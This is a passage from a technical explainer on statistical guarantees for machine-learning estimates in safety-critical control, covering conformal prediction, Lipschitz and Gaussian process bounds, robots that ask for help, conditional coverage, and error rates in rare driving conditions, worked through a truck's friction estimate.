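The 99 per cent is an average over all the sets of 999 calibration cases that engineers might have drawn to compute the margin, and over all new cases, so coverage on wet roads can be much lower. A truck uses one margin for millions of estimates, so its engineers need to know how often that particular margin covers the true value.

If the cases are independent and no scores are equal, the coverage of a margin varies between calibration sets according to a beta distribution, a family of distributions on the range from 0 to 1:

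$$\text{coverage} \sim \text{Beta}(k,\; n+1-k) = \text{Beta}(990,\,10)$$

The distribution of coverage across calibration sets has a mean of 99 per cent and a standard deviation of 0.31 percentage points. About 46 per cent of calibration sets give a margin with less than 99 per cent coverage. In one set out of 20, the error rate is above 1.57 per cent instead of the intended 1 per cent. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) points out that the usual guarantee controls only the mean of this distribution. The lower tail determines how often a calibration set gives coverage well below 99 per cent.

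Engineers can add a confidence level by choosing a larger score. Choosing the 995th smallest score gives an error rate of at most 1 per cent with about 97 per cent confidence. If the errors are normal with a standard deviation of 0.04, the margin grows from about 0.09 to about 0.10 and the gap from 13.1 to 13.4 m. *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (2026), on computing the states a machine can reach, uses the same distribution to decide how many calibration cases to collect.

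This correction makes conformal prediction equivalent to the exact binomial bound. Four of the 999 calibration cases lie above the 995th smallest score, and the exact upper bound for 4 errors in 999 cases is 0.91 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. An uncertainty wrapper bounds the error rate for a given friction value, whereas conformal prediction finds the friction value for a given error rate.

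### Very small error rates

The margin is finite only if position $k$ exists, that is, if $k$ is at most $n$. Hsu and Tsukamoto (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in Data-Driven Nonlinear Control*, state the resulting minimum:

$$n \ge \frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}$$

An error rate of 1 per cent needs at least 99 cases, and a rate of 10⁻⁵ needs at least 99,999. With one case fewer, the margin is infinite and the truck has to use the upper limit of 1.1.

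With 99,999 cases, the margin is the largest score. The true error rate for that margin is above 10⁻⁵ in about 37 per cent of calibration sets. To be 95 per cent confident that the largest score keeps the error rate within 10⁻⁵, engineers need about 300,000 cases, as the rule of three also requires. Conformal prediction avoids assumptions about the distribution, but it doesn't reduce the amount of data needed.

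It does account for rare disturbances that a fitted normal distribution misses, such as a dirty sensor that raises the standard deviation from 0.04 to 0.16 in one case out of 1,000. About 100 of 99,999 calibration cases have a dirty sensor, and they raise the margin to roughly 0.37. A prediction of 0.80 then gives a value above 1.1, so the truck keeps the worst-case gap.

Hsu and Tsukamoto apply conformal prediction to a learned model of how a machine moves. The score is the largest error over a whole run, and the controller only picks commands that would stabilise the machine even if the model were wrong by the full margin. They tested the method in simulations of four standard control problems. Their proof assumes that the errors in new runs are exchangeable with those in the calibration runs. This assumption is harder to justify than it was for the truck, because a controller can steer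 a machine into states that the calibration runs seldom reached, whereas the follower's gap does not affect the road under the leader.

Hsu and Tsukamoto mention a weighted version for such situations that gives more weight to calibration cases resembling the new conditions. Its guaranteed coverage is lower by an amount that depends on how much the distribution of errors has changed. Engineers seldom know that amount, so they can only estimate the coverage that is still guaranteed.

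### A limit on how fast friction changes

Another kind of guarantee treats the unknown quantity as a function of its inputs and assumes that the function cannot change too quickly. A function $f$ has the Lipschitz constant $L$ if its values at two inputs never differ by more than $L$ times the distance between the inputs. If the measurement error is also at most $E$, each measurement $y_i$ at an input $x_i$ limits the function everywhere else:

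$$\max_i \big( y_i - E - L\,|x-x_i| \big) \;\le\; f(x) \;\le\; \min_i \big( y_i + E + L\,|x-x_i| \big)$$

Control engineers call this approach set membership identification. Suppose the friction $f$ of one type of tyre on one type of asphalt depends only on the depth of the water on the road. Engineers measure 0.80 on a dry road and 0.62 at a depth of 1 mm. They assume that each measurement is off by at most 0.02 and that friction changes by at most 0.2 per millimetre of depth.

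At 0.5 mm, the dry measurement limits the friction to between 0.68 and 0.92, and the wet one to between 0.50 and 0.74. Both limits apply, so the friction is between 0.68 and 0.74, and a gap of 8.5 m is enough. At 3 mm, far from both measurements, the range runs from 0.20 to 1.04, and the required gap is 16.4 m.

If both assumptions are true, the friction is always within the range, not just with some probability, even at inputs unlike any in the data. But the width depends on $L$. If $L$ is 0.4 instead of 0.2, the range at 0.5 mm becomes 0.58 to 0.84, which is more than four times as wide.

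### Gaussian processes

Gaussian process regression is a learning method that returns a prediction $\mu(x)$ and a standard deviation $\sigma(x)$ for every input. The standard deviation is small near the measurements and grows with distance from them. How fast it grows depends on the kernel, a function chosen by engineers that specifies how closely the values at two inputs are related. Under certain assumptions, there is a factor $\beta$ for which

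$$|f(x) - \mu(x)| \le \beta\,\sigma(x) \quad \text{for all } x \text{ at once}$$

with a probability of at least $1-\delta$. The main assumption is a known limit $B$ on the function's norm. The norm measures how much a function varies by the standards of the kernel, so it is high for functions that change sharply between nearby inputs. If the measurements are exact, $\beta$ can simply equal $B$, and the bound is certain. With noisy measurements, $\beta$ also depends on the noise and on $\delta$.

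For the friction example, suppose the two measurements are exact and the kernel is $2^{-(x-x')^2}$, with depths in millimetres. Values 1 mm apart then have a correlation of 0.5. If the function describes the deviation of the friction from 0.70, the prediction at 0.5 mm is 0.71, with a standard deviation of 0.24. With a norm limit of 0.3, the friction is between 0.64 and 0.78 at 0.5 mm, and between 0.39 and 0.99 at 3 mm. Doubling the norm limit doubles the width of both ranges.

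*Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe, 2025) examines how engineers use this bound to tune controllers on real machines. The SafeOpt family of algorithms starts from settings known to be safe and tries a new setting only if the lower end of its range is above a safety threshold. The first theoretical values of $\beta$ were very large, and a later formula was hard to evaluate. Fiedler and colleagues know of no earlier implementation that used either. Most implementations set $\beta$ to 2 or another constant, which removes the guarantee.

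*On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024), the longer paper behind this work, tested the habit on 100 random functions with a norm of 10. Even in this fairly benign setting, some functions went outside the range given by $\beta$ = 2. In 10,000 runs on one function, the SafeOpt algorithm sometimes tried unsafe settings. Fiedler and colleagues report that a newer formula for $\beta$ gave ranges only slightly wider than those from the usual constants and kept the algorithm safe when the norm limit was correct. A norm limit that was too low again led to considerable safety violations.

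### Constants that engineers rarely know

Measurements can show that an assumed limit on a function is wrong, but they can't prove that it is right. Suppose engineers take a third measurement, at 0.5 mm, and find a friction of 0.80. The friction falls by 0.18 between 0.5 and 1 mm. Even if measurement errors account for 0.04 of this, the slope is at least 0.28 per millimetre, so the assumed limit of 0.2 is too low.

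The same measurement also rules out the norm limit of 0.3. The smoothest function through the first two points has a norm of 0.18, and adding the third point raises this to 0.41. But however many more measurements are taken, the friction could still change more sharply between them. *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (2026) notes that a finite data set can in general only underestimate the norm.

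Fiedler and colleagues think a norm limit cannot currently be derived from ordinary engineering knowledge. *Inverse Learning-Based Output Feedback Control of Nonlinear Systems with Verifiable Guarantees* (2026) calls finding a reliable limit that isn't overly cautious an open problem, then assumes one is known. *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise* (2026) makes the same assumption and lists six works from 2010 to 2025 that also do.

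Several papers try to remove or weaken the assumption. *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* estimates the norm, or an upper bound on it, from how quickly the approximation error shrinks as samples are added. The samples alone cannot rule out a higher norm, so the upper bound relies on this trend continuing. *Optimal kernel regression bounds under energy-bounded noise* (2025) derives ranges that are as narrow as its assumptions allow, even with few measurements and correlated noise. But it still needs limits on the norms of both the function and the noise, and it acknowledges that a wrong kernel remains a problem.

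*Uniform Error and Posterior Variance Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression* (2021) replaces the norm limit with the assumptions that the function is a random draw from the Gaussian process and is Lipschitz continuous. *Gaussian Process Uniform Error Bounds with Unknown Hyperparameters for Safety-Critical Applications* (2021) allows for an uncertain kernel. Its range is wide enough to contain the ranges for all kernels between two limits, which engineers must set directly or derive from a further probability distribution.

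These bounds are easier to interpret, but their probability is an average over all the functions that the Gaussian process could produce, whereas a given machine has only one function. For this reason, *Gaussian processes for dynamics learning in model predictive control* (2025), a review, recommends the non-Bayesian bounds where robust safety guarantees are required. However, those bounds depend on the norm limit, and the review says that nobody knows how to verify that limit from data.

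Fiedler and colleagues propose using only a Lipschitz constant and a limit on the noise to decide which settings are safe. The Gaussian process then only affects which safe setting is tried next, so a poor choice of $\beta$ makes the tuning slower but not dangerous. In their simulations, this method performed very well against other SafeOpt algorithms. Engineers can sometimes derive a Lipschitz constant from physics or detailed simulations, but it is less helpful for friction as a function of temperature, because a wet road can lose most of its grip within a degree or two of freezing. A constant large enough to allow for this would make the range very wide at every other temperature.

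### Robots that ask for help

A language model that plans a robot's next action chooses from a list, so there is no smooth function to bound. Conformal prediction still works because it only needs a score. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) uses it to decide when a robot should ask a person for help. In one example, the robot is told to place the bowl in the microwave, but there are two bowls on the counter, one plastic and one metal.

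The language model writes four possible actions, and the software adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then chooses among the five as in a multiple-choice test, which gives each option a probability. The software computes a threshold from the scores of 400 calibration examples, where the score is 1 minus the probability of the correct option, and puts every option with a high enough probability into the prediction set. The robot carries out the action if the set contains only one, and asks for help if it contains several.

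Ren and colleagues also correct for unlucky calibration sets. To keep the error rate below 15 per cent with 99 per cent confidence, they have to calibrate for an error rate of about 11 per cent. They tested two real robots, using PaLM 2, a language model from 2023:

| Task | Target | Correct plans | Completed tasks | Requests for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food in several steps | 75% | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps |
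| The same without help | none | 41% | 38% | none |
| Kitchen tasks | 85% | 87% | 76% | 67% of tasks |
| The same without help | none | 62% | 51% | none |

A simpler rule, which adds options until the model's own probabilities reach a chosen total, required human help in 72 per cent of the sorting steps and 81 per cent of the kitchen tasks to plan equally well. With the weaker GPT-3.5, the conformal method still produced correct plans for 87 per cent of the kitchen tasks, but required human help in 86 per cent. A worse model therefore requires more human help, just as a worse friction model requires a larger gap.

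In the kitchen, the robot chose a correct plan in 87 per cent of cases but completed only 76 per cent of the tasks, because it sometimes failed to carry out the plan. The guarantee covers only the plan and assumes that people answer correctly. Error rates of 15 or 25 per cent may be tolerable for sorting food, but guaranteeing much lower ones would require far more labelling. Labelling 400 multi-step examples took about four hours, so the 99,999 examples needed for an error rate of 10⁻⁵ would take about 1,000 hours.

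Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros (2025), in *CoFineLLM*, reduced the number of requests for help by training the language model with a penalty for sets that contain other actions besides the correct one. In a simulated grid world with a target of 95 per cent, a small model asked for help in 9.7 per cent of steps, compared with 12.7 per cent after ordinary training. The share of missions completed without any help rose from 41 to 50 per cent. In 80 missions with different objects and a different layout, 98 per cent of the plans were correct, although the guarantee doesn't cover such a change.

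In *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) object that Ren and colleagues assume a robot can carry out whatever it plans. Yuan and colleagues' robot generates ten possible movements and predicts the result of each. A model that processes both images and text then evaluates the results and can answer "none of the above". If the prediction set contains several options, the robot asks what the person meant. If it contains only "none of the above", the robot asks the person to take over and learns from the correction. When the robot placed cups, people intervened for about 6 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent when a person watched constantly and decided when to step in.

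Yuan and colleagues report that coverage reached their target of 85 per cent. But they calibrated with only 80 examples, and with that many the beta distribution of coverage has a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points. Their 40 test cases are too few to show whether the true coverage is 85 or 80 per cent.

The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes other successors that revise a robot's plans by checking explicit assumptions, or that estimate uncertainty for both single steps and whole tasks in agents that use websites.

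### What the guarantees assume

| Method | What has to be true | What the range then guarantees | When it becomes wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split conformal prediction | New cases are exchangeable with the calibration cases | The true value lies inside with the stated probability, on average over cases | The model is poor, or the error rate is very low |
| Lipschitz bound | The limits on the rate of change and on the measurement error are correct | The function lies inside at every input | The input is far from the data, or the limits are cautious |
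| Gaussian process bound | The kernel, the norm limit and the noise model are correct | The function lies inside at all inputs at once, with the stated probability | The input is far from the data, or the norm limit is cautious |

Conformal prediction suits models that process camera images because exchangeability can be approximated by collecting calibration data the way the vehicle will later encounter its cases. A Lipschitz constant for images would have to bound how much the friction can differ between two images that differ in a given number of pixels, and a few changed pixels can be the only sign of ice. Even with simple inputs, the number of measurements grows quickly. If each input takes ten values, measuring every combination requires ten measurements for one input and a million for six.

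For controller tuning, though, bounds on functions have the advantage over conformal prediction. An algorithm like SafeOpt chooses settings that differ from those it has already tried, so the new case isn't exchangeable with the old ones and the conformal guarantee doesn't apply. The bounds on functions hold for any setting the algorithm chooses, as long as their constants are correct.

The bounds also apply only to the function, but the safe gap depends on the friction of the particular vehicle in front. Suppose that differences between tyres change the friction by up to ±0.10 at the same water depth. The assumed limit on how far each measurement can be from the function then rises from 0.02 to 0.12, and the Lipschitz range at 0.5 mm becomes 0.58 to 0.84. The next leader's tyres may add another 0.10, so the truck has to allow for a friction of 0.94 and keep a gap of 14.3 m instead of 8.5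 m. With conformal prediction, engineers need no separate limit for the tyres if the calibration data come from the same mix of trucks as the leaders, because the scores already include the differences between tyres.

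## For which situations does the stated probability hold?

Suppose a truck is following another on a wet concrete road, and its software has to calculate the probability that its friction estimate is too low. The engineers' records list errors by weather and by road surface, but never by both. In this invented example, the estimates were too low in 3 per cent of cases in rain and in 0.2 per cent of cases on concrete. If the acceptable uncertainty is 1 per cent, the truck would use the fallback value based on the rain figure, but the model's value based on the concrete figure.

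Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Every case belongs to many classes, and its probability depends on which class is used to calculate it. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended the narrowest class that has reliable statistics. His rule doesn't settle the truck's case, because neither of the two classes contains the other. *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach’s Reference Class Problem* says the common view allows no inference in such a case, but argues that a reasonable and informative conclusion is often possible.

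If a tenth of all driving on concrete happens in rain, the error rate on wet concrete is at most 2 per cent, even if every error on concrete happened in the rain. It could also be zero, so we cannot tell from the records whether it is below 1 per cent.

Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that all the main interpretations of probability have a version of this problem, including the one that treats probabilities as degrees of belief, although many philosophers see it as a weakness only of the one that treats them as frequencies. Engineers therefore can't avoid the problem by asking an expert for a probability instead of counting outcomes, since the expert also has to decide which features of the situation matter.

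### On average, in each group or for every input

The 99 per cent coverage that conformal prediction guarantees is an average over all inputs. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) shows that coverage can be much lower for an individual. For example, a doctor might give each patient a range for how far a drug will lower their blood pressure. The ranges could be right for 95 per cent of all patients but wrong for every patient under 25, as long as they are right often enough for older patients. A guarantee within groups would require the ranges to be right for 95 per cent of patients in each listed age group, while a guarantee for every input would require a 95 per cent chance of being right for each patient, given everything the doctor knows about that patient.

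The difference also applies to a controller that acts on the worst value in a prediction set. Simeone notes that if the set's coverage holds only on average over observations, so does the controller's guarantee.

Suppose nine out of ten friction estimates are for dry roads and have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.04. The rest are for wet roads, where the standard deviation is 0.08. To keep the overall error rate at 1 per cent, the software can add a single margin of 0.113 to every estimate, or it can use a separate margin for each kind of road:

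| | Dry road, estimate 0.80 | Wet road, estimate 0.65 |
|---|---|---|
| One margin of 0.113 | error rate 0.24%, gap 13.7 m | error rate 7.9%, gap 9.3 m |
| Separate margins of 0.093 and 0.186 | error rate 1%, gap 13.2 m | error rate 1%, gap 11.6 m |

The single margin makes the gap half a metre too long on dry roads and 2.3 m too short on wet ones. Its stated probability also holds only while the share of wet roads stays the same. If that share rises from 10 to 30 per cent in autumn, the overall error rate rises from 1 to 2.5 per cent, while the separate margins keep it at 1 per cent. Patel and Jung point out that a limit which holds in every condition holds under every mix of conditions, provided that the cases within each condition remain similar to those in the calibration data. Heavier rain would violate this assumption.

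Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, shows how to guarantee coverage in each group by comparing a new case only with calibration cases from the same group. Engineers can choose a different error rate for each group. They can also define groups by the true answer, such as "a pedestrian is present" and "no pedestrian is present", to limit missed pedestrians and false alarms separately.

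Each group needs enough calibration data of its own. If engineers have 999 calibration cases and 1 per cent of them come from rainy nights, that group has about ten cases, but a 1 per cent error rate requires 99. The truck then has to use the upper limit of 1.1 on rainy nights.

### Why no method can guarantee every input

Smaller groups would bring the guarantee closer to the individual case, but only up to a point. Vovk proves a version of a result by Lei and Wasserman for inputs that vary continuously, so that no input recurs exactly. If a method guarantees a coverage of $1-\alpha$ for every input, whatever the distribution of the data, it must return an infinitely large set with a probability of at least $1-\alpha$. When the answer is a label from a list, the set must include each label with at least that probability.

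The proof compares two worlds that almost always produce the same calibration data. Suppose a method guarantees 99 per cent coverage for every input and returns "0.89 or less" for the friction in a certain camera image. Now imagine a second world that differs only for images almost identical to this one, where the friction is always 1.1. If such images make up one in a million, there is a 99.9 per cent probability that 999 calibration cases include none of them. The method then receives the same data in both worlds and returns the same set. For the guarantee to hold in the second world, the set for this image must include 1.1 about 99 per cent of the time, so it must do so in the first world too. The same argument applies to every other image, so the truck would almost always keep the worst-case gap.

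Vovk notes an exception for inputs that recur. If the input consists only of the wiper setting and the hour of the day, engineers can collect many cases with exactly the same input and calibrate on those alone. Engineers can also assume a limit on how fast friction changes, like the Lipschitz constant for water depth. This rules out the second world because friction could not jump to 1.1 between two nearly identical inputs. Barber and colleagues cite a large literature on methods that assume some smoothness of this kind and approach coverage for every input as the amount of data grows.

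A more modest target doesn't remove the difficulty. According to *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025), researchers have proved similar results for ranges that only have to contain the mean or the median for a given input. Barber and colleagues examine a different relaxation, in which coverage has to hold for every group that makes up at least a share $\delta$ of all cases. There is a trivial way to achieve this, which is to reduce the overall error rate from $\alpha$ to $\alpha\delta$. For any group of that size,

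$$\alpha\delta \;\ge\; P(\text{error}) \;\ge\; P(\text{error and in the group}) \;\ge\; \delta\,P(\text{error}\mid\text{in the group}),$$

so the error rate within the group is at most $\alpha$. To guarantee 95 per cent coverage in every group that makes up a tenth of all cases, a method needs 99.5 per cent coverage overall. Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do essentially better than this, judged by the average width of its ranges.

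The reason is that "every group" includes collections of unrelated inputs that nobody would think of listing. Suppose the friction value is too low for 0.5 per cent of a large set of images, no two of which are alike. One possible group consists of that 0.5 per cent and an equal number of other images, so it makes up 1 per cent of the cases and half of its friction values are too low.

For the truck, the main drawback of the trivial solution is the amount of data it needs. A 1 per cent error rate in every group that makes up at least 1 per cent of driving requires an overall error rate of 10⁻⁴, which raises the smallest usable calibration set from 99 cases to 9,999. The gap grows only from 13.2 to 14.5 m if the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.04.

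### Groups that engineers list in advance

A guarantee is much easier to provide if it only has to cover groups that someone cares about. In *Distribution Free Prediction Bands* (2012), Lei and Wasserman proposed local validity, which lies between average coverage and coverage for each input, and showed that it can be achieved with a finite amount of data. Barber and colleagues allow the listed groups to overlap. Their method computes a margin for every sufficiently large group that contains the new case, then uses the largest. If the margin is 0.19 for rain and 0.09 for concrete, the margin for a truck on wet concrete is 0.19. Coverage is then guaranteed on average over all rainy cases and over all concrete cases, but not over wet concrete cases alone.

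How many groups a list can include depends on their flexibility. Barber and colleagues measure this by the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the groups can split into members and non-members in every possible way. Suppose each group consists of all inputs within some distance of a given input. With two input variables, such as temperature and water depth, the VC dimension is 3, and a moderate data set is enough. For images with a million pixel values, it is about a million. Under conformal prediction's exchangeability assumption, a guarantee for all groups of similar images is then no better than the trivial solution if there are fewer than roughly 500,000 cases.

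Conditions such as fog have no sharp borders, so a list of groups can describe them poorly. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) mentions an alternative that requires correct coverage after weighting each case by some function of its input. A weight of 1 in rain and 0 otherwise gives the guarantee for the group "rain". If the weight is the water depth, a case at 2 mm counts twice as much as one at 1 mm.

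For stated probabilities, the counterpart is multicalibration, which computer scientists introduced in 2018 in research on fair algorithms. Let $f(x)$ be the probability of error that the software states for input $x$. It is multicalibrated for a list of groups if, for every group $S$ on the list,

$$\big|\,\mathbb{E}[f(x)\mid x\in S] - P(\text{error}\mid x\in S)\,\big| \le \varepsilon$$

The groups may overlap, and they may be defined by the software's own output, for example "all cases with a stated probability of 2 per cent". An algorithm searches for a group in which the average stated probability is off by more than $\varepsilon$, shifts the probabilities in that group and repeats. The process ends because each shift reduces the average squared difference between stated probabilities and outcomes, which can't fall below zero.

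Suppose the truck's software initially outputs a probability of 1 per cent for every road, and wet concrete makes up 5 per cent of rainy driving. The algorithm first raises the probability for all rainy cases to the observed 3 per cent. The average on concrete is now 1.2 per cent instead of the observed 0.2, so the algorithm lowers the probability for all concrete cases by one percentage point, to 0 per cent on dry concrete and 2 per cent on wet. The average in rain is then 2.95 per cent, which is close enough to 3.

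The software now gives a single estimate for wet concrete that is consistent with both records, but the true rate there could still be anything from 0 to 2 per cent. Multicalibration guarantees correct averages only over the listed groups, which did not include wet concrete.

If one model often gives much higher error probabilities than another, engineers can collect these cases and count the errors among them. The two models' average probabilities over these cases differ, so at least one average must differ from the observed error rate, and correcting that model makes it more accurate. The models can still disagree about a single case.

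The amount of data that multicalibration needs grows with the logarithm of the number of groups, so adding groups requires little extra data. But it also grows as the rarest group becomes rarer. Multicalibration matches the average stated probability to the average outcome in each group, whereas a controller with a strict threshold needs an upper bound for each group.

### A detector in fog at dawn

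In *CUBICS*, Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) keep separate statistics for each situation, which they define as a combination of conditions such as weather and time of day. They assume the error rate is roughly constant within a situation. New observations, for instance from a detector that runs in a vehicle without influencing it, update only the statistics for situations in which they may have occurred.

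The statistics take the form of "opinions", a concept from subjective logic, which extends probability theory with an explicit amount of ignorance. For $r$ successes and $s$ failures in $n = r+s$ observations, an opinion consists of

$$b = \frac{r}{n+W}, \qquad d = \frac{s}{n+W}, \qquad u = \frac{W}{n+W}$$

Here $b$ is the belief that the detector works, $d$ is the disbelief, and $u$ is the uncommitted mass, assigned to neither. They add up to 1. The constant $W$ sets how quickly $u$ falls as evidence accumulates, and Herd and colleagues use $W = 2$. The estimated probability of success is $E = b + a\,u$, where the base rate $a$ is the probability assumed before any data, here 0.5.

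They tested an object detector, YOLOv12, on images from BDD100K, a public collection of driving scenes. The recall, meaning the share of people in the images that the detector found, varied widely:

| Situation | Found | Missed | $b$ | $d$ | $u$ | $E$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 16,101 | 8,549 | 0.653 | 0.347 | 0.0001 | 0.653 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 0.650 | 0.350 | 0.0005 | 0.650 |
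| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 0.578 | 0.416 | 0.005 | 0.581 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 0.208 | 0.708 | 0.083 | 0.250 |

The pooled recall of 0.65 is close to the result for clear days because common situations dominate the pooled data. In fog at dawn or dusk, the detector found only 5 of 22 people. Herd and colleagues conclude that this result would justify either keeping the vehicle out of such conditions or collecting more data in them.

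The 22 observations support a stronger conclusion than the opinion suggests. If they were independent, a detector with a recall of 0.65 would find five or fewer of 22 people in only about one in 18,000 such samples, so the detector's recall in fog at dawn is almost certainly lower than 0.65. How much lower is unclear, because the exact binomial bounds, at 95 per cent confidence on each side, are 0.09 and 0.42. The uncommitted mass of 0.083 is small compared with that range, but it depends only on the number of observations, so a controller can't use it as a margin of error.

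The data also contain a single truck in fog at night, which the detector missed. A plain frequency would put the recall at zero. The opinion has $b = 0$, $d = 1/3$ and $u = 2/3$, and the estimated recall is

$$E = 0 + 0.5 \times \tfrac{2}{3} = \tfrac{1}{3}$$

Herd and colleagues see this as graceful behaviour, because the large $u$ indicates that the situation needs more testing. But the estimate of one third comes entirely from the assumed base rate. It would be 0.07 with $a = 0.1$ and 0.60 with $a = 0.9$. For the 22 people in fog, the same change in the base rate moves the estimate only from 0.22 to 0.28. A controller that received $E$ without $u$ could not distinguish estimates based on data from those based on the assumed base rate.

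The method combines the opinions for all situations into one figure by weighting each opinion by how often its situation occurs. For people, the result is again 0.653, with an uncommitted mass of 0.0017. This mass is 21 times the value from simple pooling because it includes the uncertainty about rare situations and about how often each situation occurs. Readers still cannot infer the result for fog from the combined figure.

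Sometimes the current situation cannot be identified with certainty. If the software assigns a probability of 80 per cent to rain and 20 per cent to dry weather, a failure adds 0.8 to the failure count for rain and 0.2 to the count for dry weather. Wrong labels are a bigger problem. Herd and colleagues relabelled observations from clear days as rarer situations and concluded that this mainly makes the situations look more alike and does not create false precision.

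Their own formulas are less reassuring when data are scarce. Suppose 22 people from clear days, about 0.5 per cent of that group, are wrongly placed under "fog, dawn or dusk", and the detector found 14 of them. The estimated recall in fog rises from 0.25 to 0.43, and $u$ falls from 0.083 to 0.043. The estimate is then much too optimistic, but the lower $u$ makes it seem better supported.

The method treats all misses within a situation as equal, although overlooking a person nearby is worse than overlooking one who is far away and half hidden. Misses may also cluster in conditions that the list doesn't distinguish, such as dark clothing at night.

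### From clear weather to rain

Patel and Jung test whether a threshold for rejecting uncertain car detections still works when conditions change. They measure the false acceptance proportion, the share of accepted detections in each laser scan that are wrong, averaged over scans. They chose a threshold to keep this proportion below 10 per cent on scans from clear weather, then used the same threshold in rain. The proportion rose from 9 to 17 per cent.

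A common quality measure gave no warning. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong detection has a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen correct one. It was 0.844 in clear weather and 0.856 in rain, so the uncertainty separated right from wrong at least as well as before. Two other transfers changed it in opposite directions, and the threshold exceeded the 10 per cent limit after both:

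| Change of condition | AUROC | Share of wrong detections before rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Near to far objects (KITTI data) | 0.915 → 0.845 | 34% → 76% |
| Clear weather to rain (nuScenes data) | 0.844 → 0.856 | 33% → 42% |
| nuScenes to KITTI, each with its own detector | 0.749 → 0.905 | 35% → 55% |

One cause in rain was that the detector itself made more mistakes. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a threshold always rejects 90 per cent of the wrong detections and 40 per cent of the correct ones. If the share of all detections that are wrong rises from 33 to 42 per cent, the share of accepted detections that are wrong rises from 7.6 to 10.8 per cent, although the AUROC can stay the same.

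The wrong detections were also spread differently across the scans. A wrong detection counts as 100 per cent in the average if it is the only detection accepted in its scan, but as 10 per cent if it is one of ten.

The uncertainty values were lower on KITTI than on nuScenes, so the threshold from nuScenes accepted about 25 per cent of the wrong detections on KITTI, compared with 8 per cent on nuScenes, even though the AUROC was higher on KITTI.

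With the stricter limit of 1 per cent, no transfer between clear weather and rain clearly exceeded it. But thresholds that demonstrably met the limit after a transfer, in any of the conditions, kept at most 29 per cent of the correct detections. A threshold can meet the limit by rejecting nearly everything, because a scan with no accepted detections counts as free of errors. Every correct detection it rejects is a missed car, so Patel and Jung call for a second limit on missed objects, which engineers would test under the same conditions.

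They describe two ways to handle several conditions. One is to set a separate threshold for each condition, which requires a signal during the drive, such as from a rain sensor, and the errors of that signal use up part of the acceptable uncertainty. The other is to set a common threshold, which needs no signal but must pass the test in every condition, so it rejects more detections than necessary in easy conditions. In the safe-distance example, a common margin of 0.186 would protect the truck on wet roads but lengthen the gap on dry roads from 13.2 to 15.3 m.

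### How many cases a recording is worth

All these comparisons between conditions count each laser scan as an independent case, although successive scans are nearly identical. Statisticians often estimate the effect of such repetition with the formula

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\,\rho}$$

where $n$ is the number of scans, $m$ is the number of scans per recording and $\rho$ is the correlation between two scans from the same recording. The validation data contain 6,019 scans, about 40 per recording. With a correlation of 0.1, they are worth roughly 1,200 independent cases. With 0.5, they are worth about 290, and with 1, only the 150 recordings count.

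Patel and Jung did not measure the correlation. When they counted recordings instead of scans, only five tests were still conclusive. All five showed that the 10 per cent limit was met, so none showed that a change of condition had pushed a threshold over its limit. The doubling in rain is therefore a warning sign, but it does not prove that rain is the cause. It comes from only 24 rainy recordings, which also differ from the others in location and traffic.

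Even 150 may be too high a count, because some recordings are excerpts from the same drive. For the 1 per cent limit, engineers need 299 independent recordings in every condition to select a threshold, and at least 368 more to test it. Only 9 to 12 rainy recordings were available for each step, which was too few even for the 10 per cent limit, where selection alone takes 29.

*CUBICS* has the same problem, because several people can appear in one image, behind the same fog. If the 22 people came from only a handful of images, the odds of one in 18,000 would no longer apply.

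### The cost of finer situations

Suppose engineers have 30,000 independent calibration cases, spread evenly over 100 situations, and the acceptable uncertainty is 0.1 per cent. The friction model makes 15 errors, all of them in one situation. How the engineers group the cases determines what the truck does, at a confidence level of 95 per cent for each bound:

| Grouping | Upper bound on the error rate | What the truck uses |
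|---|---|---|
| One group | 0.08% | The model's value everywhere, including where 5% of values are wrong |
| 100 groups | 1% in each of the 99 groups without errors | The fallback value everywhere |
| The bad situation and the rest | 0.01% for the rest | The fallback value only in the bad situation |

With 100 groups, each has only 300 cases, too few to establish an error rate of 0.1 per cent. The last grouping is clearly the best, but the engineers found it only by looking at the errors. Its bounds, like those for the leaves of an uncertainty wrapper, can therefore be trusted only after the engineers count the errors again on fresh data.

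*A Practical Solution to the Reference Class Problem*, an essay on statistical evidence in court, proposes choosing classes by model selection. Such methods balance a finer division's better fit to the data against the risk that it merely fits chance patterns. This needs care in safety decisions, because a rare situation with few cases will often show no clear difference from the rest. Merging it with them then gives it the error rate of the common situations without evidence that this rate applies.

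The number of situations also grows quickly. Twenty yes-or-no conditions give more than a million combinations, most of which no test vehicle will encounter. Herd and colleagues suggest hierarchical or factored models, which share information between situations. A factored model might assume, for example, that fog raises the error rate by the same factor at noon and at dawn. Such a model needs less data, but its assumption may fail in the combinations nobody has tested.

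Engineers can also deliberately record more data in rare conditions. If a tenth of the test drives take place on rainy nights instead of a hundredth, they collect data for that condition ten times as fast. The raw error rate over all drives then no longer matches normal use, so they have to weight each condition's error rate by how often that condition normally occurs.

According to the essay on court evidence, statistics can be manipulated when no principle determines the classes. A manufacturer could merge foggy mornings with enough clear days for the combined figure to pass. One safeguard is to fix the classes before anyone sees the errors. Patel and Jung did this by recording their conditions and limits, with a date, in version control before they computed any results, although they added the count by recordings later.

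## Should noise and lack of knowledge be reported separately?

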